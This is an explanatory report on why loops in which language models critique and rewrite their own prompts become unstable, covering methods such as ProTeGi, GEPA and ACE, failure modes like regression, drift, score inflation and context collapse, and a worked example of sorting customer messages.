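# Instability in loops where AI feedback repeatedly rewrites prompts

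## How a model-driven prompt-rewriting loop works

A prompt is the text that a language model receives before each task, including standing instructions, background and sometimes a few worked examples. Small changes in wording can change the results a lot, and for years people looked for good wordings by trial and error. A prompt-rewriting loop uses language models to do that search. One model does the task with the current prompt, a model criticises the results, and a model rewrites the prompt based on the criticism. A test then decides whether the new version replaces the old one, and the cycle repeats. The loop does not need access to a model's weights, which is a large part of its appeal, because the owners of many strong models sell only the use of them.

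Such loops often improve results, but one mistake can affect more than a single answer because each cycle starts from the text the last one produced. If a mistaken instruction gets into the prompt at the second cycle, it affects every task before the third and is part of the text the model then rewrites. We call a loop stable if later cycles keep what earlier ones gained. Stability matters more in practice now that people do less of the checking. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that work for days at a time and take over part of the assessment and revision that humans used to do.

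### One cycle, step by step

In *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*, Pryzant, Iter and colleagues (2023) printed the instructions they gave to each model, so their method, ProTeGi, is a good example to examine closely. They tested it on four classification tasks, including detecting hate speech and "jailbreaks", which are attempts to get an AI system to break its own rules.

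The cycle begins with the task model using the current prompt to answer a batch of examples whose correct answers are known. A program then collects the examples the model gets wrong.

The critic then receives the current prompt and four of the errors, and is instructed to give reasons why the prompt could have led to them. Pryzant and colleagues call each reason a textual gradient. In ordinary machine learning, a gradient is a list of numbers showing how to adjust a model's parameters. The written criticism is meant to guide changes to the prompt in the same way, though Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, doubt that it does. The instruction treats the prompt as the cause of the errors, even though the cause could be a wrong label or an example that no wording would fix. It also covers only failures, so the critic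 isn't told which cases the prompt already handles well.

The rewriter then receives the prompt, the same errors and one of the reasons, and writes a new version. It does not see the successes either. Another call to the model paraphrases each new version twice to try similar wordings. With four reasons for each group of errors, this produces a dozen candidates per group. ProTeGi then tests eight randomly chosen candidates for each parent prompt.

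The last step is the acceptance rule, the test a new prompt must pass to replace the current one. ProTeGi carries the four best candidates forward (a "beam search") and limits testing by trying the promising candidates on more examples than the others. Other loops keep a single prompt. Melcer and colleagues distinguish "naive" selection, in which the new version immediately replaces the old one, from "validated" selection, in which it does so only if it performs better on a separate set of examples. The examples a loop uses to compare versions are its selection set. A careful experimenter also keeps a held-out set, which the loop never uses for feedback or selection, to measure how good the final prompt is.

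When a program can't check a task's answers by matching text, a language model acts as the judge and supplies the score or verdict. One model may fill every role in the loop, or several may share them. In *TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4o criticised and rewrote prompts for GPT-3.5, a weaker and cheaper model. On a word-sorting task, a model also compared each answer with the correct one.

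The loop also needs a stopping rule. It usually stops after a fixed number of cycles or when scores level off, according to *Automatic Prompt Optimization via Heuristic Search*, a survey by Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025). The stopping point affects the result. Pryzant and colleagues ran six steps, and test scores on all four of their tasks peaked at around the third.

### The general update

Singh, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents are Strong Prompt Optimizers*, write the whole family of methods as one formula:

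p(t+1) = Π[ p(t) ⊕ ρ(p(t), φ(t)) ]

Here p(t) is the prompt at cycle t, and p(t+1) is the next prompt. φ(t) is the feedback from running the prompt, such as transcripts, errors, written criticism or bare scores. The function ρ takes the prompt and the feedback and proposes a change, so in a loop like ProTeGi it covers both the critic's reasoning and the rewriter's plan. ⊕ applies the change to the text. Π accepts or rejects the result, and if it rejects, p(t+1) is the same as p(t). With naive selection, Π accepts every result. The formula also fits methods that keep several prompts at once if p(t) stands for the whole collection.

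What the loop is meant to raise is the expected score of the prompt over all the tasks it will ever meet:

J(p) = E[ R(p, x) ]

where x is a task drawn from those the system will face, R(p, x) is the score the task model earns on it under prompt p, and E is the average over such tasks. Nobody can compute J. The acceptance rule has to work from the average score on a selection set, often of a few dozen examples, and an average contains no record of which examples went right.

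The plus sign in the circle may mislead, because text does not add up the way numbers do. In *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested instructions on grade-school mathematics problems. "Let's think step by step" scored 71.8%, and "Let's solve the problem together" scored 60.5%. A sentence combining the two ideas, "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step", scored only 49.4%. Adding a sentence to a prompt can also change the effect of the sentences already there. Nor do the edits have a clear step size. A numerical method can take a smaller step when it overshoots, but Pryzant and colleagues let the model decide how large each edit should be.

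### Rewriting an answer, rewriting a prompt

An older and simpler loop works in a similar way but revises answers instead of prompts. In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had one model write an answer, criticise it and revise it, for at most four rounds. The model received all its earlier drafts and comments at each revision. The last draft was the result by default, but it was not always the best. When the task was to invent acronyms, for instance, a revision could improve one aspect and worsen another, so Madaan and colleagues had the model score several aspects of each draft and used the scores to choose one.

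Yuksekgonul and colleagues use the term instance optimization for this kind of work, which aims only to improve the solution to one problem. Prompt optimization aims for one prompt that serves all the questions of a task. The difference matters for stability because an error in an answer loop affects only one user's answer and doesn't carry over to the next question. But if a prompt loop adds a rule that misfiles one message in fifty, a service that handles 10,000 messages a day will misfile 200 a day until somebody changes the rule. The next rewrite will also start from a prompt that contains the rule.

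Findings about answer loops therefore apply only partly to prompt loops. An answer loop usually works on a single case with no correct answer to test against, while a prompt loop usually has labelled examples and can compare versions. Both depend on a model's ability to find the fault in a text and fix it without damaging the rest, so evidence about answer loops is useful on that point.

### A short history of the methods

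APE, the first of the well-known methods, had no critic. Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022) presented it in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*. It shows a model a few inputs with their correct outputs, has the model infer the instruction, and keeps the proposals that score highest. Zhou and colleagues also tried repeated rounds, generating new variants of the best instructions each time. The top score tended to stay the same, and they made a single round their default.

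ProTeGi, published in May 2023, gave the model written criticism of a prompt's errors and used beam search to choose which rewrites to keep. OPRO, published that September by Yang and colleagues at Google DeepMind, uses no written criticism. It shows the model the 20 best prompts so far with their scores, ordered from worst to best, along with a few sample tasks, and asks for a better prompt. Yang and colleagues noticed that poor prompts on the list could mislead the model, especially early in a run, so they generated eight new prompts at each step to make the process more stable.

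*DSPy* (Khattab, Singhvi and colleagues, 2023) moved from single prompts to pipelines, programs in which several model calls feed one another. It records runs that score well on a chosen metric and adds their steps to the prompts as worked examples. Its feedback therefore consists of successes, whereas ProTeGi used criticism of failures. *TextGrad* (2024) returned to criticism and passed it backwards through a chain of model calls, from the final result to the prompt that started the chain. In its prompt experiments, a new version replaced the old one only if it did better on a validation set, called a selection set in this report.

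MIPROv2 grew out of MIPRO, which Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024) described in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs*. In MIPRO, a model drafts instructions for every stage of a pipeline in advance, and the system gathers worked examples as DSPy does. The system then fits a statistical model to scores on small batches to predict which combinations of instructions and examples are likely to do well, and periodically tests the leading ones on the full training set. The scores guide the choice among drafts but do not lead to new ones, so MIPRO is more a search than a rewriting loop and cannot build one edit on another.

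*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) feeds back much more text than its predecessors: the task model's reasoning, its tool use, and messages from the evaluation, such as a compiler's error report. A new prompt must first beat its parent on a small batch of examples. GEPA then scores it on every example in a separate selection set, and continues to generate new prompts from those that are the best so far on at least one example, even if their average is mediocre. A prompt that leads on many examples is more likely to become a parent. At the end, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average. Agrawal and colleagues report gains over MIPROv2 on every benchmark they tried.

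GEPA is also the method that appears most often in products. Databricks' *MLflow Prompt Optimization (beta)* offers it ready-made, and MLflow's *Systematic Prompt Optimization for OpenAI Agents with GEPA* shows how to use it on agents built outside DSPy. The GEPA project itself claims on its website that Google ships it as the official engine for optimising agents, and in its code repository that it has more than 50 production uses. Researchers have begun to question whether the loop is needed. Singh and colleagues replace it with a single pass, in which a coding agent analyses a fixed collection of transcripts and writes the new prompt.

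### A worked example: sorting customer messages

An invented example shows how such a loop can make progress and do damage at the same time. An online shop wants a model to sort customer messages. Its first prompt, version 0, reads: "Work out what the customer needs and file the message under billing, delivery or account." The selection set has 20 messages about billing, 20 about delivery and 10 about accounts. A new version replaces the current one if the model files more of these 50 messages correctly with it.

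Version 0 gets 34 right. The task model assigns the delivery category to nearly any message that mentions an order, including eight billing messages and eight account messages.

In the first cycle, the critic looks at some of the misfiled billing messages ("You charged me twice for my order"), and the rewriter adds a rule that any message mentioning a charge, a payment or a refund is billing. The new prompt classifies all 20 billing messages correctly but misfiles five delivery messages, such as "I paid for express shipping and nothing has come". The total is 37, and the loop accepts version 1.

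The second cycle introduces a rule that anything about passwords, logging in or the website belongs under account. This fixes all eight errors in the account messages but causes four new errors, three in messages about billing (such as "Your website charged me twice") and one in a message about delivery. The total is now 41.

In the third cycle, the critic receives the delivery errors that the first two rules caused. The rewriter adds a rule that any message about a late or missing parcel is a delivery message, whatever else it mentions. Six delivery messages are classified correctly again, but four billing messages are now misclassified, such as "My parcel never came and I want my money back", which the shop counts as a refund request. The total is 43.

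| Version | Billing right (of 20) | Delivery right (of 20) | Account right (of 10) | Total right | Total wrong | Newly right | Newly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 20 | 2 | 34 | 16 | – | – |
| 1 | 20 | 15 | 2 | 37 | 13 | 8 | 5 |
| 2 | 17 | 14 | 10 | 41 | 9 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 13 | 20 | 10 | 43 | 7 | 6 | 4 |

The score has risen at every cycle, from 68% to 86%. Version 3 still gets seven of the 50 messages wrong, but version 1 got all seven right, so at least one version has got each message right.

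### Drift, regression, oscillation and inflation

A regression is a failure on a case that an earlier version handled correctly. The seven billing messages are regressions, but the acceptance rule could not detect them because it compared only overall scores (34 with 37, 37 with 41, and 41 with 43). Finding regressions requires comparing two versions case by case.

Oscillation is a repeated swing between opposite errors. In the example, each version confuses billing and delivery messages in only one direction. Version 0 files eight billing messages under delivery, versions 1 and 2 file five delivery messages under billing, and version 3 files four billing messages under delivery. Three cycles are too few to tell whether the swings would die out. Yang and colleagues use the word more loosely, for accuracy that goes up and down during a run.

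Drift is change in a prompt's content or effect that builds up over cycles, whether or not the score falls. The shop's prompt began by asking what the customer needs, but by version 3 it is mostly a list of trigger words, with one rule that overrides the others. Drift can also be abrupt. In an example from Pryzant and colleagues, a prompt for detecting jailbreaks missed a request for child-grooming techniques disguised as a school project. A single rewrite changed the task to deciding whether a message was related to child grooming.

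Inflation is a prompt's score on the selection set minus its accuracy on the held-out set. Suppose the shop tests the first and last versions from the run on 200 new messages. Version 0 gets 136 right, or 68%, the same as on the selection set. Version 3 gets 152 right, or 76%, compared with 86% on the selection set. Its inflation is 10 percentage points, and the true gain is 8 points instead of 18. Yang and colleagues often found similar inflation, with training accuracy, which they used to select prompts, 5 to 20 points above test accuracy. They add that this does less harm when all the candidates are inflated by similar amounts, because the best one still scores highest.

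Drift, regression, oscillation and inflation can occur separately. A prompt may drift for many cycles without regressing if the rewriter changes only wording that no case depends on. Regression needs just two versions, while oscillation needs at least three, and a loop can oscillate with a level score when it gains as many cases on one side as it loses on the other. Inflation concerns one prompt and two sets of examples, and it can be present after the first cycle if the loop has picked the luckiest of many candidates. A check for one of these problems may therefore miss the rest. If the shop re-ran all 50 old messages after every rewrite and rejected any version that broke one, it would prevent regressions on those 50 but would not detect inflation.

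## What the critique contributes to each rewrite

A critique describes a fault in the prompt, a cause and a proposed fix. If the fix were usually right, each cycle would start from a better prompt than the last, and the loop would need little else to stay stable. The term "textual gradient" implies that critiques work this way. Several experiments have tested this idea by giving the critic false information or none at all.

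### The gradient analogy

In numerical training, a loss L measures how wrong a model's output is, and the gradient of L shows how L would change with each of the model's parameters. The chain rule traces the loss back through several stages. If the parameters θ determine the output y, and y determines L, then

∂L/∂θ = ∂L/∂y · ∂y/∂θ

One step of gradient descent moves the parameters against the gradient:

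θ′ = θ − α · ∂L/∂θ

where α is the step size.

In the textual version, θ is the prompt, y is the task model's answer, and L is a written evaluation of that answer, which can be as simple as the question, the model's answer and the correct answer. A language model supplies the "derivatives" by answering questions. The first three rows of the table follow Melcer and colleagues, and the last two describe features that Yuksekgonul and colleagues built into TextGrad.

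| Numerical training | Textual counterpart |
|---|---|
| ∂L/∂y | Ask how the answer should change to get a better evaluation |
| ∂L/∂θ, by the chain rule | Ask how the prompt should change so that the answer improves in that way |
| θ′ = θ − α · ∂L/∂θ | Tell the model to update the prompt using this feedback |
| Adding up gradients over a batch | Join the criticisms end to end |
| Momentum (a memory of past gradients) | Show the rewriter earlier versions of the prompt |

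Suppose the online shop's prompt leads the model to label "Your website charged me twice" as "account". The answer to the first question might be that the label should be "billing", because the customer disputes a charge. The answer to the second might be that the prompt should focus on what the customer wants rather than where the problem arose. The rewriter then works that advice into the prompt.

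Some of the mathematics has no counterpart here. Numerical training calculates ∂y/∂θ, the effect of the parameters on the output. A critic has no such calculation to rely on. It reads the prompt and the answer and guesses how different wording would have changed the answer. Without a step size α, the guarantee of progress is lost too. If g is the gradient of a smooth loss, then for small steps

L(θ − αg) ≈ L(θ) − α‖g‖²

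so a small enough step lowers the loss whenever g is not zero. No edit to a text is small enough to be safe in this sense, since adding the single word "not" can reverse a rule.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues call the gradient a metaphor, but it still implies a prediction that is easy to test. A numerical gradient computed from wrong answers points towards those answers, so a model trained on them gets worse.

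### Training on false answers

Melcer and colleagues ran this test on three tasks: GPQA Diamond, a set of expert-level science questions; Web of Lies, puzzles about who is telling the truth; and Multistep Arithmetic, which uses invented operators. Claude 3.7 Sonnet filled every role. Each loop had 30 training questions and used three per cycle for 10 cycles. They ran every variant 30 times with naive selection but only five times with validated selection, in which the loop wrote three candidate prompts per cycle and compared them with the current prompt on 50 other questions.

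To create false answers, the experimenters marked the next option in the list as correct on GPQA, made up a random answer on Web of Lies, and added a random number between −10 and 10 to the answer on Multistep Arithmetic. Training on false answers instead of true ones did not significantly reduce accuracy in any of the 12 combinations of task, rewriting method and selection method they tested.

Leaving out the correct answers did more harm than falsifying them, but only in the naive runs on Web of Lies. One possible reason is that Claude often gave up on these puzzles and answered "unknown". Most of those replies still count as wrong under a false answer key, so the critic has something to criticize.

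Two other changes tested the structure of the loop. The first replaced the three questions with a single instruction to improve the prompt in light of the evaluations. This made results worse on Web of Lies in the naive runs and made no significant difference elsewhere. The second removed the training questions. When Claude merely reworded the prompt, accuracy did not improve significantly on any task. When Claude was told to improve the prompt's quality and accuracy, results improved on GPQA and Multistep Arithmetic. Feedback from examples still produced better results than this instruction on Multistep Arithmetic, and on Web of Lies in the naive runs.

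The lack of a detected difference between true and false answers is stronger evidence in the naive runs than in the validated ones, because the naive comparisons had more power, or chance of detecting an effect of a given size. For a large effect, 0.8 standard deviations, Melcer and colleagues put the power of each comparison at 0.79 in the naive runs and 0.12 in the validated ones. The naive runs therefore make a large loss from false answers unlikely, but a modest one remains possible. The validated comparisons provide almost no evidence either way, because each would miss a large loss about seven times in eight. More runs would have been expensive, as the experiments already cost about $42,500 in model use.

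False answers may matter more when they are used to choose which prompt to keep, but only one result suggests this. Among validated loops already trained on false answers, falsifying the validation answers too lowered accuracy on Multistep Arithmetic (p = 0.024, against a threshold of 0.025). The other two tasks showed no significant loss, but with five runs per condition, only a very large loss would have been detectable.

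A longer run also tested the analogy with numerical training, which usually memorises 30 examples after going over them ten times. The prompt loop did not memorise its examples. Its accuracy on the training questions was about the same after 100 cycles as after the first ten, and loops trained on false answers failed to learn those answers. In 2023, Yang and colleagues had seen accuracy keep rising over many steps with older models. Melcer and colleagues suggest that newer models write a fairly complex prompt at the first attempt, which leaves later cycles less to add.

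### General advice and lucky finds

They attribute the false-answer result to the loops mostly discovering the right format and general advice, such as reasoning step by step, avoiding the answer "unknown", or being brief enough to fit a length limit. Such advice rarely depends on the correct answer to any particular question. An optimised prompt printed in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) fits this explanation. The rule labelled most important in that prompt is never to return an empty answer, because an empty answer scores zero.

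Melcer and colleagues traced one of their best Web of Lies prompts to a run in which another model evaluated the answers without being given the correct ones. They tested the prompt's eight sections separately and found that the third accounted for its strong performance. That section states that the puzzles always have definite answers and that "unknown" is a sign that more analysis is needed. This is false, because some characters' honesty cannot be determined. In the cycle that produced the section, the task model had answered "unknown" throughout, and the evaluator declared that all three people in one puzzle were telling the truth, although the honesty of one could not be determined. The critic turned this mistake into a general principle, and the rewriter put it in the prompt.

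Accuracy rose because "unknown" is rarely the right answer and Claude gave it too often. Evaluations based on the true answers typically led to a milder and more accurate instruction that told Claude to try several approaches before concluding "unknown". Claude often followed this only in part, gave up early and scored lower. The false critique therefore produced the better prompt, at least for a test set with few questions whose correct answer is "unknown".

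A second case study examined whether validation helps by protecting a good prompt from a bad replacement or by giving the loop more chances to find a good one. On Web of Lies, with a model as evaluator, validating one new candidate per cycle was not significantly better than accepting every rewrite (p = 0.44), but validating five was (p = 0.0014). Most of the benefit in that setting therefore seems to have come from extra attempts. Melcer and colleagues are cautious about generalizing this result, because running 100 cycles should also have provided plenty of attempts but brought little improvement.

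### Critics that say the same thing whatever the errors

In an earlier experiment, *Are Large Language Models Good Prompt Optimizers?*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to critique and rewrite prompts for Llama 2. In some runs, they replaced the real errors with invented ones by flipping Llama 2's answers. Results were comparable to those from runs with real errors on three of four tasks and slightly lower on the fourth, which involved counting objects.

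Ma and colleagues sorted the critiques of the counting prompts by topic and found much the same mixture whether the errors were real or invented. GPT-4 often complained that the model might not count "a" or "an" as one, even when the prompt already covered this. From the second step on, more than half the critiques repeated something already said about the same prompt. Ma and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 may be making educated guesses based on its prior knowledge of the task.

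Those guesses still had some value. Ma and colleagues took prompts produced by one or two rounds of critique and had GPT-4 reword them without changing their meaning. On most tasks, the best result from this beat both rewording the original prompts and continuing with critiques. So the critiques had added useful content, but the rewriter's first wording often kept that content from helping.

Work on related loops suggests that accurate evidence can save time even when it hardly changes the final result. *REFLEX* (2026) describes a loop that rewrites solutions to control tasks rather than prompts, and its critic sees an image of how the current version behaved. On one simulated task, all ten runs reached the target score whether the image was correct, blank or taken from another version. They needed an average of 5.5 model calls with the correct image, 9.5 with the blank one and 14.7 with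 the wrong one. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) studied a loop that writes software tests, comparing real feedback with a placebo that scrambled which test had caught which fault. In one comparison, real feedback was 0.13 percentage points better with one model and 0.50 points worse with another. Neither difference was distinguishable from zero.

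### Which edits go with better scores

If critics tend to give general advice, it matters whether that advice suits the task. In *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, Gong and Wen (2026) compared each prompt with the next in the logs of optimisation runs and recorded the change in accuracy. Their main analysis covers 2,095 such pairs. GPT-4o rated every prompt on features such as clarity and irrelevant content, and a text search found inserted phrases such as "make sure to".

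Optimisers do not choose edits at random, so a simple comparison of average gains could mislead. Gong and Wen first estimated e(X), the probability that an edit made under conditions X would increase a given feature. The conditions include the old prompt's length, the room left for improvement, the model and the dataset. With T = 1 for edits that increased the feature and T = 0 for the rest, each edit received the weight

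w = T · P(T=1) / e(X) + (1 − T) · P(T=0) / (1 − e(X))

Edits that were unusual for their conditions get more weight, which makes the two groups alike in everything measured. The estimate is the first group's weighted average gain minus the second group's. Four of the 75 tests remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

| What the edit increased or added | Tasks | Difference in gain | Main support |
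|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant or irrelevant material | Sequential | −6.0 points | One dataset |
| Advice to monitor one's own reasoning | Sequential | +6.2 points | The same dataset |
| General directives ("make sure to", "do not") | Mathematics | −10.3 points | Mostly one of two datasets |
| Calls to be brief or simple | Logic | −8.3 points | Both datasets |

The evidence behind these figures is uneven. The mathematics result depends heavily on MultiArith, where accuracy after adding a directive was 27.7 points worse before weighting, compared with 1.9 points on the other dataset. Accuracy on the mathematics tasks also started at 97% on average, so edits could lower it far more than they could raise it. For the first row, Gong and Wen use word count to check GPT-4o's ratings of irrelevant material and report that the two agree, but on the sequential task longer prompts were associated with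 gains of 9.7 points, the opposite sign.

Gong and Wen do not treat the associations as causal, and they are right not to, because weighting can only balance what they measured. An optimiser may add "make sure to" because a prompt is already doing badly, in which case the directive is a result of the poor performance. Edits also occur together, and about a quarter of the pairs added both directives and step-by-step phrasing. In the logs, step-by-step edits tended to go with losses in mathematics, but when Gong and Wen tested a carefully structured step-by-step prompt on a small model with 25 grade-school problems, accuracy rose from 28% to 60%.

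The main analysis also doesn't study critique directly. Its pairs come from MIPROv2, which drafts its instructions in advance, so an "edit" is the difference between successive candidates. A larger set of 17,708 pairs from TextGrad and GEPA served only as a rough check on the direction of some effects. The study's hypothesis that the same advice can help on one task and hurt on another is reasonable, but nobody has yet tested it by inserting the edits at random.

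### The case for the analogy

Comparing prompt rewriting to numerical optimisation can suggest good designs even if the analogy is inaccurate. In *Unleashing the Potential of Large Language Models as Prompt Optimizers*, Tang, Wang and colleagues tried a textual version of each part of a numerical optimiser. For the step size, they told the rewriter how many words it could change and lowered the limit during the run. With GPT-4 rewriting prompts for Llama 2, this raised average accuracy on four reasoning tasks from 43.2% to 45.0%. Showing the rewriter similar past prompts, their version of momentum, also helped. Starting with small edits and gradually allowing larger ones, which often steadies numerical training, brought no gain.

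Tang and colleagues compared rewriters that saw only prompts and scores with rewriters that also received a written critique, or textual gradient. Adding the critique lowered accuracy in all 15 comparisons, by between 0.1 and 2.1 points. Their results support limiting edit size and keeping a memory of earlier attempts, but not adding the critique. The models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and stronger critics may do better.

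The evidence for critiques is stronger in loops that start with a bad prompt. *ESPO* (2026) gave several optimisers a deliberately weak prompt that scored 31.1% on average. COPRO, which uses no written critique, raised this to 50.9%, while GEPA and ESPO, which both use critiques, reached 70.9% and 74.7%. On a tweet-sentiment task, the weak prompt told the model to lean towards "negative", a fault that shows up clearly in the errors. Melcer and colleagues began with neutral prompts that had no such fault, such as "Answer the given multiple choice question". The two results are compatible if critiques are good at exposing a wrong instruction but much worse at improving an adequate one.

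Another response is to check the critique before acting on it. In *TextualVerifier*, Situmorang, Krisnadhi and Wibisono (2025) had a model break a critique into steps, write alternative versions of each step, choose among them by majority vote and recombine the chosen versions. They tested this with Gemini 1.5 Pro on 412 science and machine-learning questions, using TextGrad to improve answers rather than prompts. Checking the critique raised accuracy from 68.2% to 70.4%, a gain of about nine questions. Checking the rewritten answer instead lowered accuracy to 65.0%, with a drop of 18.8 points on the machine-learning questions. A vote among versions from one model can remove occasional errors, but it will not correct a mistake the model makes consistently, such as assuming that every puzzle has a definite answer.

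### Why the new prompt still needs a test

A plausible critique is no evidence that the next prompt is better, but a loop with naive selection acts on it anyway. Critics wrote much the same comments about real and invented errors, and a false claim about logic puzzles raised accuracy more than a true one did.

Zhou and Cheng (2026), in *What Should the Reflector See?*, measured how much testing can make up for an uninformed critic. They used Qwen3.5-9B in every role and ran the same search for 20 cycles on five datasets, changing only the information given to the rewriter and how the loop chose among candidates. Rewriting from only the task description and the current prompt gained an average of 1.4 points on held-out questions. Testing each candidate on three examples before it could go forward raised the gain to 4.5 points. With the same test, rewrites based on a random mix of successes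 and failures gained 3.6 points.

Showing the rewriter only failures gave the largest average gain, 8.0 points, but most of it came from one mathematics dataset, where accuracy rose from 34.0% to 67.7%. On the other four datasets the average gain was 1.5 points, compared with 2.5 for blind rewriting with the quick test. These figures come from one run per dataset, and retesting an unchanged prompt on one dataset moved its score by more than a point, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

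Even beating the previous prompt was a weak sign of progress. Of the nine strategies, blind rewriting without the quick test ranked best at producing prompts that outscored their predecessors on the selection set, but its final prompts ranked last on held-out accuracy.

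## How repeated rewriting lengthens, shortens and alters a prompt

If none of the online shop's 50 test messages mentions a gift card, a rewrite can delete the only rule about gift cards and still pass.

Repeated rewriting can lengthen a prompt through accretion or shorten it through compression. In accretion, each failure adds a rule and nothing removes the old ones. This is the natural result when the critic sees only errors, and it is how the shop's prompt grew by one rule per cycle. In compression, a model rewrites the whole prompt and omits some of the detail. The risk of losing detail seems greatest when the prompt is already long, since a short prompt often grows even when a model rewrites all of it.

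In *Beyond the Answer*, Pandey, Ye and Li (2026) ran a simplified version of GEPA with DeepSeek-V3.2 writing the prompts, and the final prompts were often about twice as long as the first ones. The prompts shifted from stating what to do to explaining how to do it. The algebra prompt came to include Eisenstein's criterion (a test for polynomials), warnings about formatting errors, and a procedure for statements that turn out to be false. Accuracy rose from 91.7% to 100% on algebra and from 88.9% to 94.4% on science questions. Every score in the study is a multiple of 1/36, which suggests that the tests had 36 questions and the gains were three and two questions. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the task model, the longer prompts scored the same as the ones they grew from.

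### Context collapse

The best-known case of compression comes from *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which studied Dynamic Cheatsheet, a method in which a model keeps a document of lessons from past tasks and rewrites all of it as new tasks come in. The tasks came from AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes code to operate simulated apps such as email and music players. At step 60 the document had 18,282 tokens (words or parts of words), and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model cut it to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored without the document.

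Zhang and colleagues call this context collapse and regard it as a risk of any method that has a model rewrite the whole document. That is plausible, but their evidence is one case study, and they do not report how often it happens. The scores appear to come from AppWorld's 168 normal test tasks. If so, the agent solved five more tasks with the long document than with none, and 11 fewer with the short one. Chance could explain part of those differences, though not the loss of 99% of the text. In their main comparison, Dynamic Cheatsheet still beat the unaided agent by an average of 9.5 points across four AppWorld measures.

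Detail can also leak away slowly. Suppose each full rewrite keeps any given rule with probability r, and lost rules never return. The expected share of the original rules left after n rewrites is

S(n) = rⁿ

If a rewriter preserves each rule with probability r = 0.98 per cycle, the chance that a rule survives n = 20 cycles is rⁿ = 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67. On average, the prompt therefore loses about a third of its rules in 20 cycles and about 70% in 60.

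The formula assumes that a surviving rule faces the same risk in every cycle, whatever happened before. If the rules also survive independently of one another, the losses will be steady. A single rewrite of a prompt with 100 rules would lose about two of them and almost never more than ten.

Collapse violates both assumptions. When a model summarises the text instead of copying it, most of the rules disappear together. Zhang and colleagues observe that this tends to happen once the text has grown large. As an extreme case, suppose 98% of rewrites keep everything and 2% erase everything. The expected share left after 20 cycles is still 67%, but now there is a two-in-three chance that the prompt is complete and a one-in-three chance that it is empty. Measurements over the first few cycles would probably show no loss.

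### Brevity bias

Zhang and colleagues also describe brevity bias, a slower tendency for optimisation to favour short, generic prompts and drop details that matter in practice. In their example, loops for writing software tests kept producing nearly the same instruction, to create unit tests that ensure methods behave as expected.

*The Prompt Alchemist* (2025) applied existing prompt optimisers to test generation for real programs. It found that the prompts written during a run shared similar phrases, which confined the search to a small part of the possible wordings. The optimised prompts could also leave errors uncorrected, such as trying to create an object from an abstract class, which the programming language forbids. This is good evidence that the prompts were too alike, but it does not show that they got shorter.

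Evidence about length is mixed. Zhang and colleagues say GEPA treats brevity as a strength, but its prompts doubled in length in Pandey and colleagues' runs. Even a doubled prompt can be short compared with an 18,000-token document. Zhang and colleagues report that on AppWorld, the agent read about 169,000 input tokens per task with GEPA's prompt, 172,000 with the original prompt and 366,000 with their own method.

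Short prompts work better for some tasks. Zhang and colleagues accept that questions that require searching several documents often benefit more from concise instructions, and that a number puzzle such as the Game of 24 may need only one reusable rule.

### How ACE avoids full rewrites

The proposed remedy, ACE (Agentic Context Engineering), stores the prompt's lessons as a list of separate entries called a playbook. Each entry has an identifier, a short piece of advice, and counts of how often the advice helped and how often it did harm. In the shop's playbook, an entry might be "billing-04, helpful 31, harmful 2: a customer who disputes a charge needs billing, even if the message mentions the website."

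The task model first works on a task and points out which entries were useful or misleading. The critic then reads the transcript and draws lessons from it, in up to five rounds. The rewriter turns those lessons into a few new entries and writes nothing else. An ordinary program, with no language model involved, adds the new entries to the list and updates the counters. The program also looks for duplicates by comparing the entries' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It can do this after every addition or only when the playbook becomes too long. In symbols,

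P(t+1) = D[ P(t) ∪ Δ(t) ]

where P(t) is the playbook at cycle t, Δ(t) is the set of new entries, and D removes duplicates.

The rewriter cannot lose old entries by accident because it never has to reproduce them. A bad cycle can add a harmful entry, but it leaves the others unchanged.

Zhang and colleagues ran ACE with and without the incremental updates, using DeepSeek-V3.1 in every role. The table shows results on AppWorld's normal test tasks. The second measure is stricter because it requires success on every task in a group of related tasks.

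| Version | Tasks completed | Groups completed |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 63.7% | 42.9% |
| ACE without incremental updates | 67.3% | 46.4% |
| ACE | 76.2% | 64.3% |

ACE lost most of its gain without the incremental updates, although it still beat the unaided agent. Its other parts mattered less. Averaged over four AppWorld measures, the full version of ACE scored 59.4%, compared with 42.4% for no adaptation. Its score fell to 56.8% with a single pass over the training tasks, and to 55.1% when the separate critic was also removed.

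On FiNER, a benchmark in which a model labels figures in financial reports with one of 139 types, accuracy was 78.6% when the playbook was limited to 10,000 tokens and 78.3% when the limit was 100,000. Either the playbook stayed small or the extra detail was not needed. Three settings for removing duplicates, from aggressive to cautious, gave 77.0%, 73.9% and 78.6%. The middle setting has no obvious reason to be the worst, so differences of a few points between single runs may be due to chance.

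ACE also depends on the information available to its critic. When ACE learned during the FiNER test without access to the correct answers, accuracy fell from 70.7% to 67.3%.

### Independent tests of ACE

Later studies have been less favourable. In *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran ACE with three models of 9 to 31 billion parameters, far smaller than DeepSeek-V3.1. They tested 11 combinations of model, benchmark and type of feedback, and built three playbooks for each. The average score was 51.2 with a playbook and 54.4 without one.

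Individual results varied widely around the average. One playbook raised a model's success in a text-based household game from 74.9 to 97.5, while another lowered the same model's AppWorld score by 69.6 points. The order of the training tasks, together with random variation in the agent's actions, could determine whether a playbook helped or hurt. In one AppWorld combination, three runs of the same procedure scored 82.5, 58.9 and 30.0, compared with 78.4 without a playbook.

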